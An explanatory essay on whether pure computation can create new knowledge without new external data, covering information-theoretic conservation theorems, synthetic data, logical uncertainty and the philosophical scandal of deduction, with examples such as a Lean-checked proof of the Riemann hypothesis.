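# Whether Pure Computation Can Create New Knowledge Without New External Data

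## What is the dispute about?

The dispute is about how much a reasoner, human or machine, can learn by working on what it already has, without new observations, measurements or testimony. It arises in information theory, the philosophy of mathematics and AI research. One side argues from theorems about information that processing data never adds information about the data's source, so a closed system cannot come to know more than it started with. The other side points to mathematics, where people have made discoveries by thought alone since antiquity. AI researchers have taken up the question because they now train models partly on material generated by other models, and because the answer bears on how much a machine far more intelligent than people would still need to observe the world.

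### The coin and the digit

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and covers it with a cup before anyone can see how it landed. Nobody knows the result, and nobody knows the quadrillionth decimal digit of pi either. The record calculation of pi stopped at 314 trillion digits, after nearly 110 days on a single server, according to Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026). A careful person would treat the two unknowns in much the same way, giving heads a probability of one half and each possible digit one tenth. But a longer run on a bigger server would reveal the digit, while someone would have to lift the cup to learn how the coin landed, however powerful the server.

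*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses nearly the same pair. It describes a computer whose program everyone knows, but whose output may still be unknown, either because the input came from a coin toss that nobody saw or because nobody has had time to work out what the program does (perhaps it computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even). Ignorance of the coin toss is empirical uncertainty, which is about how the world happens to be and which observation can remove. Ignorance of the digit is logical uncertainty, which is about what follows from what one already knows and which computation can remove. Most practical questions involve both. A weather forecaster lacks readings from the middle of the ocean, as well as the computer time to work out everything that the existing readings imply.

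Logical uncertainty affects only bounded reasoners, meaning those with limited time and memory. Every physical reasoner is bounded, but ordinary probability theory describes one that is not. Garrabrant and colleagues show this using the 87,653rd digit of pi. If that digit is a 7, the fact follows from arithmetic, and so from "1 + 1 = 2". Under the laws of probability, a consequence must be at least as probable as the statement it follows from. A reasoner who obeys those laws must therefore be as sure of the 7 as of 1 + 1 = 2, and can't give it a probability of one tenth, though that seems sensible before the digit has been calculated. The laws fit only a reasoner with logical omniscience, one that knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Formal theories of logical uncertainty try to do without that assumption.

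### Counting in bits

The argument against computation depends on a way of measuring uncertainty that Claude Shannon published in 1948. An outcome with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise. Heads on a fair coin has probability one half and carries one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Entropy is the average surprise over all the outcomes:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

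A fair coin therefore has an entropy of one bit. If the coin is bent so that it lands heads nine times in ten, heads carries only about 0.15 bits, because everyone expects it, and tails carries 3.32. The average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. The best possible code would therefore compress a long record of the bent coin's tosses to about 47 bits per hundred tosses.

Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is written I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. If a witness peeks at the fair coin under the cup and reports the result with 90% accuracy, a listener who began with one bit of uncertainty is now 90% sure of the result, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The report therefore carried 0.53 bits about the coin. Copying, translating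 or analysing the report can never raise that figure, however much computing power the listener uses. This follows from the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot increase its mutual information with the source it came from.

The digit of pi has one value with probability 1, so its entropy under Shannon's measure is zero and nothing can have any mutual information with it. By this accounting, the 110 days on the server produced no information about pi. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, count this as a defect of the theory, in which only random things can contain information. The careful person who gave each digit a probability of one tenth would put their ignorance at log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and would expect it to fall to zero once the digit was known. Shannon's measure shows that drop only if someone treats the digit as random,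 which a reasoner who saw every consequence of the definition of pi could not do.

### Where the outside begins

External data are observations, measurements or testimony that a system receives from outside rather than computes from what it already holds. Pure computation is any processing, including random search, of the data, axioms and programs that the system already holds. External data need not come from people. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, stress that a machine could read instruments and run experiments with no person involved and would still be receiving external data.

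Some cases, such as random numbers, are hard to classify as either computation or external data. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed into a long string that no fast test can tell from real coin flips, but every digit follows from the seed. A hardware generator measures physical noise, so its digits do come from outside. For most purposes this difference doesn't matter. Li, Sun and Deng (2026) point out in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* that random bits with no connection to the source leave the mutual information unchanged. Such bits help a searcher try many candidates but reveal nothing about the source, so random search can safely count as computation.

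A clock reading, by contrast, is external data, even though it looks trivial. A system cannot work out the present time by reasoning from stored facts. It can count its own steps without outside input, but it needs a fact about its hardware to turn the count into seconds.

Whether the analysis of a stored archive uses new external data depends on when one starts counting. The measurements originally came from outside, but a system that analyses them today takes in nothing new. Its analysis is therefore pure computation, although the results may well concern the physical world. Zenil and colleagues nevertheless list retained evidence among the things that keep a system grounded, meaning open to correction from something other than its own current output.

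The proof checker is the hardest case to classify. Li and colleagues class it as an external signal. They require a useful signal S to satisfy I(X;S|D) > 0, meaning that S carries information about the source X beyond what the data D already contain. But a proof checker is a program. If the system already holds that program, the checker's verdict on any candidate proof follows from what the system holds, so I(X;S|D) is zero and running the checker is pure computation on the definitions above. If the system has to send its proofs to a checker whose code it does not have, the verdicts are a kind of testimony and so count as external. The classification matters because the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) finds that the quality of checking limits how far a model can improve through its own training loop. The survey ranks program execution and formal proofs highest and the model's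 unaided judgement lowest.

### New to whom?

"New" causes as much confusion as "outside". Something can be new to humanity, new to a particular bounded reasoner, or new even to an ideal reasoner, who already sees every consequence of what it knows. If the Riemann hypothesis follows from the accepted axioms of mathematics, an ideal reasoner who knows those axioms already knows that it is true, but a proof would be new to humanity.

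In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis, which is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood family, lie on a single line. The function's behaviour governs how the prime numbers thin out. Mathematicians tried and failed to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of an argument. Volunteers had finished checking it by the next day, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

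According to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), the main theorems rest on just three core axioms. Anyone who accepted those axioms had implicitly accepted everything that follows from them, and an ideal reasoner would already have known all of it. In this sense, pure computation cannot create new knowledge without new external data, whatever theorems it proves.

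Pure computation can clearly give new knowledge to a reasoner with limited computing power, even without new external data, though in a rather trivial sense. Any laptop can compute the 87,653rd digit of pi in moments. The digit would be new to almost everyone, but learning it would not improve anyone's understanding.

Pure computation can also create knowledge that is new to humanity, and this case is far from trivial. On 19 November nobody could have justified the claim that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Two days later anyone could, although nobody had observed anything about the zeta function in between. Programs also did the checking, and the Lean and Mathlib communities report that two of them are mathematically guaranteed, assuming set theory, to accept no invalid argument.

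Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks establish that the proof is valid but do not explain it. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. People have learned that the hypothesis is true but have hardly begun to learn why. Alpöge also guided Claude for months, and that guidance was external data relative to Claude alone. The example is a clear case of new knowledge without new external data only if the reasoner is Alpöge and Claude together, with the mathematics they already had.

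### The two positions

The case against computation starts from the example of the witness and the 0.53 bits. A model's training data are a sort of report about the world, and whatever the model does afterwards processes that report. Li and colleagues write that "no computation on observed data can create new information about the underlying source". A model that trains on its own output, with no independent signal about what is right, can at best keep the information it had, and it will usually lose some of that to sampling errors. Zenil and colleagues add that when one family of models both proposes the changes and marks them, a rising score may show only that the models increasingly agree with themselves. None of these researchers denies that machines can improve, but they hold that improvement has to be checked against something beyond the model's current outputs, such as an experiment,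 a measured result or a formal proof.

Those who think computation can create knowledge argue that the theorems are correct but ignore how much computation reasoning takes. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that received the rules but no human games and taught itself to play at a superhuman level. The rules and the training algorithm are both short, and the large network they produced contains almost no new information as measured by Shannon's theory or by Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string, with no limit on running time). Finzi and colleagues think these measures miss the obvious point that a reasoner with limited computing power can't use a consequence it can't reach, and that working one out is learning by any standard that could matter to the reasoner. They propose epiplexity as a measure of how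 much structure a learner can extract from data with a given amount of computation.

Neither side disputes the theorems. Zenil and colleagues grant that, under finite resources, a better search can make usable some of the information a system already had. Finzi and colleagues get their results by changing the observer, not by finding an error in Shannon's work. A fair part of the disagreement disappears once each side specifies who the knowledge is supposed to be new to. The remaining question is factual and harder to answer: how much of what people want to know can be worked out from existing information, and how much requires new data? The cause of some disease may already follow from published results that nobody has put together, or it may depend on a measurement that nobody has made, and it can be difficult to tell which by reasoning alone.

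### Running short of text

The question now matters commercially to companies that build language models, because they may run out of public human text to train on. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the effective stock of this text at about 300 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and forecast that, if trends continued, models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Outsiders cannot easily tell how close the companies are to that limit, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes for several of their largest systems (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*). The same report found that synthetic data had still not replaced real data in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training.

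A company can train on the same books again, but Silicon Canals observes in an article on the forecast that doing so creates no new human observations. That is a serious limit if the remaining questions are like the coin. If they are like the digit, the books may hold many answers that nobody has yet worked out, and the company should buy more processors to find them.

Some investors are betting on new external data. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes two companies that sell only training data. Snorkel AI, which has experts set the standards for specialised datasets, reached a valuation above 3.5 billion dollars, triple that of a year earlier. Mecka AI raised 60 million dollars to record ordinary people wearing motion sensors as they make coffee or repair appliances, so that companies can train humanoid robots on the movements.

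## What do the information-theoretic limits prove?

The case against computation creating new knowledge rests on the data processing inequality and on later theorems that extend the same idea from random sources to individual strings. The proofs are short, but most of the trouble comes from their assumptions, which are easy to forget when people reduce a theorem to a slogan.

### The inequality and its proof

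Let X be how the coin under the cup landed, D the report of a witness who peeked, and Z whatever a listener produces from that report. Z may be a copy, a translation, a statistical analysis or the output of an enormous neural network, as long as the listener works from D and has no other access to X. Mathematicians write this condition as X → D → Z and call it a Markov chain. Lecture notes from TTIC, a computer science institute in Chicago, describe it as choosing Z with knowledge of D but without using the "history" about X. Someone who already knows D therefore learns nothing more about X from Z, which is written I(X;Z|D) = 0.

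For every such chain, the data processing inequality holds:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D)

The proof uses the chain rule, by which the information that D and Z jointly carry about X equals the information in one of them plus whatever the other adds. Notes from IISc, the Indian Institute of Science, apply the rule in both orders:

I(X;D,Z) = I(X;D) + I(X;Z|D)

I(X;D,Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;D|Z)

The right-hand sides must be equal, and I(X;Z|D) is zero, so I(X;D) = I(X;Z) + I(X;D|Z). Mutual information is never negative, so I(X;Z) can't be larger than I(X;D). The information lost is I(X;D|Z), which is how much someone who has only Z could still learn about X from the witness's own words.

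When processing involves no randomness, the limit also has an intuitive explanation, which *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) gives in passing. Mutual information depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, and a function can only rename outcomes or merge them. Renaming leaves the information unchanged because it can be reversed, like a faithful translation, and merging can't add information because it only removes distinctions between outcomes.

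D must include all the relevant information the listener already has. Suppose a police laboratory uses software trained on a million other number plates to sharpen a blurred photograph of one. The sharpened image may well reveal more about the plate than the blurred photograph alone, because the software also draws on the other plates. The inequality still holds once D includes both the photograph and the training data.

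### Witnesses and messengers

The witness is right 90% of the time, so the report carries 0.53 bits about the coin. Now suppose the witness tells a messenger, who gets the report backwards one time in ten. The messenger's version is correct if both people were right or both were wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. A listener who hears it is left with this much uncertainty:

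0.18 × log₂(1/0.18) + 0.82 × log₂(1/0.82) ≈ 0.68 bits

The message therefore carries only 0.32 bits. A second messenger with the same failing would reduce this to 0.20 bits, and after nine messengers less than 0.01 bits would remain.

No computer, however fast, can repair the damage. The message is a single bit, and a program without randomness can only pass it on, reverse it, always answer "heads" or always answer "tails". Passing the bit on or reversing it keeps the 0.32 bits, and a constant answer keeps none.

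Letting the program toss its own coins doesn't help either. If R stands for those tosses, the chain rule gives I(X;Z,R) = I(X;Z) + I(X;R|Z), and the last term is zero because the program's coins are independent of the one under the cup. The program may guess correctly by luck, but nobody can tell whether the guess is correct without lifting the cup.

More independent witnesses provide more information. If three such witnesses each peek with 90% accuracy, their reports together carry about 0.86 bits, and the majority is right 97% of the time. Three copies of one person's report carry about 0.53 bits, the same as the single report. Independent witnesses often agree word for word, so their reports can look identical to the copies, and a careless analyst can easily mistake the copies for fresh evidence.

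### Synthetic patients

Researchers who enlarge a dataset with artificial records risk making this mistake. Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026) analyse it in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* using Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity θ, such as the recovery rate for a drug. More Fisher information allows a smaller standard error (the usual measure of how far off an estimate is likely to be).

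Suppose analysts collect real data D, build a generator from D and nothing else, and use it to produce synthetic data S. Dale and colleagues prove that

I_{D,S}(θ) = I_D(θ)

so the real and synthetic data together contain exactly as much Fisher information about θ as the real data alone. The probability of obtaining both D and S is the probability of D multiplied by the probability that the generator, given D, produces S. Only the probability of D depends on θ, because the generator has no access to the drug or the patients except through D. Fisher information measures how the logarithm of the whole probability responds to changes in θ, and a factor that doesn't vary with θ drops out.

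Statisticians already use a simple generator of this kind, the bootstrap. It repeatedly draws observations at random from the original sample to show how much an estimate would vary from one sample to another. Statisticians accept that a million redraws from a study of a hundred patients don't make it as informative as a study of a million. Dale and colleagues argue that the same limit applies to more elaborate generators.

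The consequences for a medical study could be serious. If 30 of 100 patients recover after taking a drug, the estimated recovery rate is 30%, with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. If the analysts then add 9,900 synthetic patients and analyze all 10,000 as though they were real, the usual software will give a standard error of about 0.46 points. The estimate will look ten times as precise, though nobody has learned anything more about the drug.

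Synthetic records from elsewhere can contain new information, but it may be hard to tell how much. Dale and colleagues describe a hospital that merges its own records with synthetic ones from a repository covering many hospitals. If the repository built its generator partly from this hospital's patients, those patients count twice in the merged data. Even without overlap, the synthetic records can't contain more information about θ than the real records behind them, and they may contain none, as when a generator produces the same random noise whatever data it receives. An analyst who treats synthetic records as equal to real ones, and keeps adding them, will end up with conclusions that describe only the generator.

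The limit matters in practice here, but it covers less than the paper's title might suggest. Dale and colleagues restrict the argument to statistical inference and exclude the use of synthetic data to improve predictive models. They also point out that synthetic data can carry an analyst's own knowledge into a model. An image classifier trained on rotated copies of photographs, for instance, learns not to identify sky by its position at the top of the picture, because the people who rotated the images already knew that orientation shouldn't matter.

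### Single strings

Shannon's theory deals with random sources, which makes it awkward for measuring the information in one particular object. As Grünwald and Vitányi note, a source that emits one of two possible messages has at most one bit of entropy, even if each message is as long as an encyclopaedia. Andrei Kolmogorov thought the theory suitable for a stream of congratulatory telegrams but couldn't see how to apply it to a novel. His alternative, Kolmogorov complexity, measures a string *x* by its shortest program, and mathematicians write it K(*x*). The counterpart of the earlier limit is:

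K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

Here K(*f*) is the length of the shortest program for the processing step *f*. The limit holds because the shortest program for *x* can be joined to the program for *f* with a little code that passes *x* from one to the other. The combined program outputs *f*(*x*), so the shortest program for *f*(*x*) can't be any longer. The constant *c* covers the connecting code.

The record calculation of pi produced 314 trillion digits, which occupy about 130 terabytes even when tightly packed. But a program of a few thousand bits, including 49 to specify the number of digits, can print them all given enough time, so the Kolmogorov complexity of the whole output is at most a few thousand bits.

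Leonid Levin proved the corresponding result about what one string reveals about another. He summarizes the idea in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (Levin 2026, first published in 1984): "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime!" The mutual information of two strings, I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y), is roughly the number of bits saved by compressing them together instead of separately. Processing *x* without randomness can increase its information about *y* by at most about the length of the program used. Random processing can exceed that limit only by luck, and Grünwald and Vitányi put the probability of gaining *d* bits on the order of 2⁻ᵈ, which is roughly one in a million for 20 bits.

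Levin had also published versions for infinite sequences without proofs. *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974* (2019) supplies them. The version for processing without randomness requires the output to be infinite too. If the processing stops after finitely many symbols, the result may contain more information than the input and the program together.

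These theorems count the length of the program because a program can already contain the answer. A program that contained next year's newspapers could print them from an empty input without discovering anything. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove a modern form of the result, which they call "no information ex nihilo". They consider a reasoner who can look up a large body of background information *q* and uses a short program, possibly with random bits, to write a predictor. On average, the information the predictor contains about unseen data, beyond what *q* already provides, is at most the length of the short program plus a constant. So an engineer can give a machine access to everything the engineer knows, but can't create extra information about the data it will encounter.

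Generating every possible answer does not identify the correct one. Ebtekar and colleagues discuss Jorge Luis Borges's fictional Library of Babel, which contains every possible 410-page book. A short program can print the entire library, including a volume of next year's news, but the directions to that volume would be about as complex as the volume itself.

### Free computing time

None of these results limits computing time. Levin ignores speed except in a brief section, and Ebtekar and colleagues state that they ignore both time and memory. Shannon's theory makes the same assumption implicitly, by defining H(X|D) as the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who has already drawn every possible conclusion from D.

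Suppose someone picks two 500-digit primes at random and publishes only their product. The product determines the primes, so H(X|D), the entropy of the primes given the product, is zero. By Shannon's measure, everyone who has seen the product already has all the information about the primes, and someone who then factors it gains no more. But for anyone who wants to read messages encrypted with those primes, the difficulty lies entirely in factoring the product.

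A program can find a proof of any provable theorem by going through every possible text in order of length and stopping at the first one that a proof checker accepts. It needs only the statement of the theorem, the axioms, the checker and a simple loop, so the proof has hardly any more Kolmogorov complexity than those ingredients, even if it runs to millions of lines and the search takes longer than the age of the universe. Levin's theorem does not rule out this discovery, because by its measure the proof adds almost no information.

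A reader can thus use a proof checker to identify valid proofs in the Library of Babel, because a proof's validity depends only on its text and the axioms. No such checker exists for next year's newspapers, so a reader would have to wait for the events to learn which ones are accurate.

Finzi and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict between the theorems and successes such as AlphaZero's to this assumption. Measures that take computing time into account, such as their epiplexity, add to the classical theory, and their results don't follow from the theorems described here.

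### From theorem to slogan

In *Information, Energy and Intelligence*, a talk in memory of the physicist David MacKay, Lawrence (2026) compares the promises of perpetual motion cars in 1925 with those of a superintelligence singularity in 2025, and asks whether both face the same fundamental impossibility. The comparison has some basis because, according to Ebtekar and colleagues, earlier work by two of them presented one of the conservation results as a generalisation of the second law of thermodynamics.

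Lawrence's physical argument starts from Landauer's principle, that erasing information requires energy, and it follows that thinking uses energy. Perpetual motion fails for a stronger reason, because the machine would have to deliver work without any supply of energy. A computer that proves theorems uses plenty of electricity. It would break an information-theoretic law only if it delivered information it hadn't received about a random source, and proving a theorem doesn't require that.

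To see this, let X be the answer to whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. Like the digit of pi, the answer is fixed, so its entropy is zero and nothing can have any mutual information with it. Whatever D and Z are, the data processing inequality therefore becomes

0 ≤ 0

This was true in October 2026, when nobody had a proof, and still true in December, when anyone could download one. It would also have been true if mathematicians had never found a proof, so the inequality can't be used to show that the discovery was possible or impossible.

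A defender of the slogan might reply that the people working on the hypothesis were uncertain whether it was true. Suppose a mathematician in October gave it a probability of 95%. That corresponds to an entropy of about 0.29 bits, so the inequality now seems to have something to limit. Perhaps the axioms held only part of that information, and reasoning from them could never supply the rest.

Ordinary probability theory rules out this reply, because it makes every consequence at least as probable as the statement it follows from. Given the axioms, the hypothesis therefore has probability one and zero entropy, so the axioms already contained all the information in it. By these laws, a mathematician who was certain of the axioms in October should have been certain of the hypothesis too, rather than 95% confident.

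If the mathematician's probabilities obey the laws, the entropy is zero and the inequality again reduces to 0 ≤ 0. Realistically, they don't obey the laws, and then the inequality's proof doesn't apply to them, because it relies on those laws. Specifically, the proof requires I(X;Z|D) = 0, which means that someone who knows D learns nothing about X from Z. But if D is the axioms and Z is a proof that a computer has derived from them, a real mathematician who knows the axioms learns a great deal from reading Z.

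The question can also be random instead of the answer. If someone picks a random position among the 314 trillion known digits of pi and asks which digit is there, the answer has about 3.32 bits of entropy. The position determines the digit, so the question already contains all 3.32 bits of information about the answer, as does the digit a computer calculates. The inequality therefore holds as 3.32 ≤ 3.32, however long the calculation takes.

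The theorems about single strings have slightly more bearing on mathematics, because a fixed string can have high Kolmogorov complexity. Levin considers the list of all true statements of arithmetic with fewer than ten billion symbols and compares it with the library of all mathematical publications. He postulates that the two share almost no information. That sounds like a harsh verdict on mathematicians, but the same accounting gives the consequences of a short list of axioms almost no information in total, however many libraries they fill. It concerns the complete list of truths, which no short program can print, and has no bearing on whether somebody can prove the next theorem. (Chaitin's theorem, about what a given set of axioms can prove, comes from the same branch of mathematics.)

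### What the theorems do forbid

The theorems do rule out gaining information by computation alone about a contingent source, meaning one that could have turned out differently. If two possible states of the world would have produced a given archive with equal probability, studying that archive gives no evidence for one over the other. A listener with one report from the witness can't become more than 90% sure of the coin, on average, however long they think about the report. A system that has taken in nothing since last year can't have gained information about events since then beyond what its records already implied.

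This is an upper limit, though, and a reasoner with limited computing power may be far below it. Someone who has just read the product of two enormous primes has all the information about them in Shannon's sense, but can't yet name either one. Similarly, an archive of physical measurements may contain information that no one has yet worked out. The theorems limit what people could learn from the archive, but don't show how much of that they have already learned.

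Ebtekar and colleagues apply this distinction to the history of AI. They argue that much modern software was in principle derivable from what people knew in 1960, since researchers wrote it with the help of mathematical reasoning and old datasets. The same is not true of astronomical data from modern telescopes or unpredictable turns in culture and politics. With unlimited computing, perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They leave open how much of that design is a historical accident and how much follows from the task of predicting language.

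## If a conclusion is contained in its premises, how can deduction teach anything?

By information theory's measure, deduction adds no information, and philosophers reached the same difficulty through logic. In a valid deduction, the conclusion can't be false if the premises are true, so anyone who accepts the premises seems to have already accepted the conclusion. D'Agostino (2013), in *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic*, finds an early statement of the puzzle in a 1934 textbook by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. They argued that if the premises don't contain the conclusion, the inference isn't valid, and if they do, the conclusion isn't new. No inference could then be both valid and useful. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka later called this the scandal of deduction.

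Ann is standing at her front door without her keys. She knows that they are in the house or at the office. If they are in the house, she can't get in, and if they are at the office, she can't get in either. She concludes that she can't get in, although she doesn't know which place the keys are in. With P for "the keys are in the house", Q for "the keys are at the office" and R for "Ann can't get in", she has inferred R from "P or Q", "if P then R" and "if Q then R".

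### What a sentence rules out

The most precise argument that Ann has learned nothing comes from a theory of meaning that borrows from Shannon. *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (Carnap and Bar-Hillel, 1952) identifies the information in a sentence with the possibilities it excludes. Its example is a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and young or old. Each person has four possible entries, so the census has 64 possible results. The report that the first person is a young man and the second a young woman leaves four results open and excludes the other 60. The report that the first person is male or not male excludes none, so it carries no information.

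It follows in two steps that a valid inference never adds any. Suppose A implies B. Then B is true in every possibility in which A is true, so any possibility that B excludes is one that A excludes as well:

Cont(B) ⊆ Cont(A)

where Cont stands for the set of excluded possibilities. What B adds for someone who already knows A is whatever "A and B" excludes beyond A alone. But "A and B" excludes exactly what A does, so nothing remains.

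In Ann's case, there are eight combinations of true and false for P, Q and R, including two in which the keys are in both places. "P or Q" excludes the two combinations in which P and Q are both false. The other two premises exclude the three in which P or Q is true and R is false, so the premises together exclude five. The conclusion excludes the four combinations in which R is false, all of which the premises already exclude.

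Carnap and Bar-Hillel also measured the amount of information. One of their measures has the same form as Shannon's surprise, log₂(1/*p*), but *p* is the logical probability of the sentence. If the eight combinations are equally likely, the premises carry log₂(8/3), or about 1.42 bits. R carries one bit by itself but adds none once the premises are given.

By the same reasoning, "17 × 19 = 323" carries zero bits, as Carnap and Bar-Hillel themselves pointed out. They explained their measure by imagining an "ideal" receiver with a perfect memory and logical omniscience, who would not need to work anything out, and they compared this fiction to the ideal gas of physics. They allowed that the sentence might, in another good sense, carry a lot of information for some people, so they never denied that Ann could learn something. Other philosophers nevertheless took the measure to show that deduction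 in general conveys no information.

### Is the novelty only in the mind?

*The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2008) quotes a 1945 passage in which Carl Hempel holds that all mathematical proof only repeats what its premises already contain. For example, "this figure is a triangle" follows from "this figure is a right triangle" and repeats part of it. In the same way, Hempel held, Pythagoras' theorem adds nothing objective to the postulates of geometry, though it may be "psychologically new" to someone who hadn't noticed that they implied it.

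Hintikka replied that this view turns mathematics into a kind of therapy that removes the mental blocks stopping people from seeing what is in front of them. A simpler objection is that factoring the product of two 500-digit primes is unlike overlooking something obvious. Neither people nor computers can do it, so the difficulty can hardly be psychological.

Ludwig Wittgenstein instead blamed the notation, claiming in the *Tractatus* that in a suitable one we could recognise a logical truth by inspecting it. For simple logic, the truth table is such a notation. It lists every combination of true and false. Ann's table has eight rows, and you can see at a glance that R is true in every row where all three premises are true. But each additional sentence letter doubles the number of rows. A table for 30 letters has more than a billion rows, and one for 300 has more rows than there are atoms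 in the observable universe.

There are reasons to doubt that a shorter notation exists. For first-order logic, which includes "all" and "some" and which mathematicians need for almost everything, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can identify every logical truth and reject everything else. Truth tables can do this for propositional logic, which has only connectives such as "and", "or" and "if", but they are slow. D'Agostino and Floridi cite Stephen Cook's 1971 theorem, which shows that a fast procedure for this problem would give fast procedures for a large family of other hard problems. Most computer scientists believe that no such procedure exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

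Michael Dummett thought that philosophers had arrived at this position by trying too hard to show that deduction can't go wrong. They maintained that anyone who recognises the premises as true has already recognised the conclusion as true. Dummett objected that mathematics would then be "merely a matter of getting things down on paper". On that view, the months that Alpöge spent guiding Claude to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have been clerical work.

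### Seeds and beams

The older view was that mathematics does extend knowledge. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant distinguished two kinds of judgement. An analytic, or explicative, judgement breaks a concept into parts that people were already thinking in it, "although in a confused manner". A synthetic, or augmentative, judgement adds something that no analysis of the concept could have discovered. Kant classed arithmetic and geometry as synthetic but held that they don't depend on experience. He argued that people can't find 12 just by analysing the idea of the sum of 7 and 5, and that they have to count, perhaps on their fingers.

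Carnap and his colleagues in the Vienna Circle rejected this view in their 1929 manifesto. They recognised only empirical statements, which we test by observation, and analytic ones, which are true because of what their words mean. Mathematics doesn't depend on observation, so they had to class it as analytic. This kept mathematics certain, but D'Agostino argues that it also forced them to call it empty of content.

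Gottlob Frege had refused that choice in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884). He believed that arithmetic follows from logic alone, which made it analytic, and also that its proofs extend our knowledge. Definitions contain their consequences, he wrote, as seeds contain plants and not as a house contains its beams. One can look at a house and count the beams, but nobody can tell what a fruitful definition will yield until they have done the work. The comparison captures what Hempel's triangle leaves out, though it doesn't explain what the growing consists of. (It is also slightly unlucky, since a seed needs water and light from outside.)

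### Hintikka's two kinds of information

Hintikka tried to find something objective that increases during a proof. In *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics*, he points out that a sentence doesn't always show which possibilities it excludes, and that some apparent possibilities disappear only when someone draws inferences. For example, a description in which Anna is older than Ben, Ben is older than Carl and Carl is older than Anna may seem possible until a reader infers from the first two claims that Anna is older than Carl. Surface information is what a sentence carries while such merely apparent possibilities still count, and depth information is what it carries once they have all been eliminated.

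Depth information is information as Carnap and Bar-Hillel defined it, and no deduction increases it. Surface information increases as reasoning rules out apparent possibilities. Hintikka attributed the increase to steps that introduce new individuals into an argument, as when a geometer draws a line that the theorem doesn't mention. He thought these steps were what Kant meant by synthetic reasoning.

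D'Agostino and Floridi take up the philosopher Sequoiah-Grayson's criticism that Hintikka's measure registers a gain only for some deductions about relations, such as "older than". It registers none for deductions that use only properties of single things, such as "all biologists are scientists", or for propositional logic. By this measure, Ann still learns nothing. Hintikka accepted the result for propositional logic because a mechanical procedure can settle any question there. He had called measures of information that nobody can calculate "well-nigh absurd", but a truth table can always be calculated in principle. D'Agostino and Floridi answer that a measure is nearly as absurd if nobody can calculate it in practice, which is the case for a truth table with 300 letters.

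### Where the supposition enters

D'Agostino and Floridi's own account starts from the information a reasoner actually holds. A truth table makes "P or Q" true only when at least one of P and Q is true. But Ann can have the information that the keys are in the house or at the office without having the information about which. D'Agostino and Floridi therefore replace the truth tables with rules that use only information already held. A reasoner may infer Q from "P or Q" and "not P"; R from "if P then R" and P; and "not P" from "if P then R" and "not R".

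They count these inferences as uninformative because anyone who understands "or" and "if" can make them on sight. They also prove that a computer can decide whether a conclusion follows by these rules alone, and that the time this takes grows only with the square of the problem's length.

Ann's conclusion doesn't follow by these rules alone. To get anything out of "P or Q" she would need the denial of one half, and to get anything out of the other premises she would need P, Q or "not R". She has none of these. (She could combine her premises into longer sentences, but that wouldn't help.) The proof has to go another way:

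1. Suppose P. Then R follows from "if P then R".
2. Suppose instead that P is false. Then Q follows from "P or Q", and R follows from "if Q then R".
3. P is either true or false, and R follows in both cases, so Ann can drop the supposition and assert R.

Ann couldn't tell from the premises whether the keys were in the house. For a moment she reasoned from information she didn't have. D'Agostino and Floridi call this virtual information, after the virtual particles of physics, which appear in pairs and promptly annihilate each other. On their account, an inference is informative when every proof of it needs virtual information.

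They compare the manoeuvre to laying a triangle on top of its mirror image, which requires lifting it out of the plane and turning it over. Creatures who knew only two dimensions would have to imagine a third to see that the triangles match. The triangles don't change and nobody measures anything, but the reasoning goes beyond what was given before returning to it. This is close to what Kant meant by "augmentative", and it occurs in the part of logic that even Hintikka thought trivial.

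Suppositions can also be nested. If Ann had four premises, each leading to R from a different combination of P and Q, she would have to suppose P and then, while still supposing it, suppose Q. The depth of an inference is the smallest number of simultaneous suppositions needed to prove it, so her original argument has depth one. Making several suppositions in turn, dropping each before the next, does not add to the depth.

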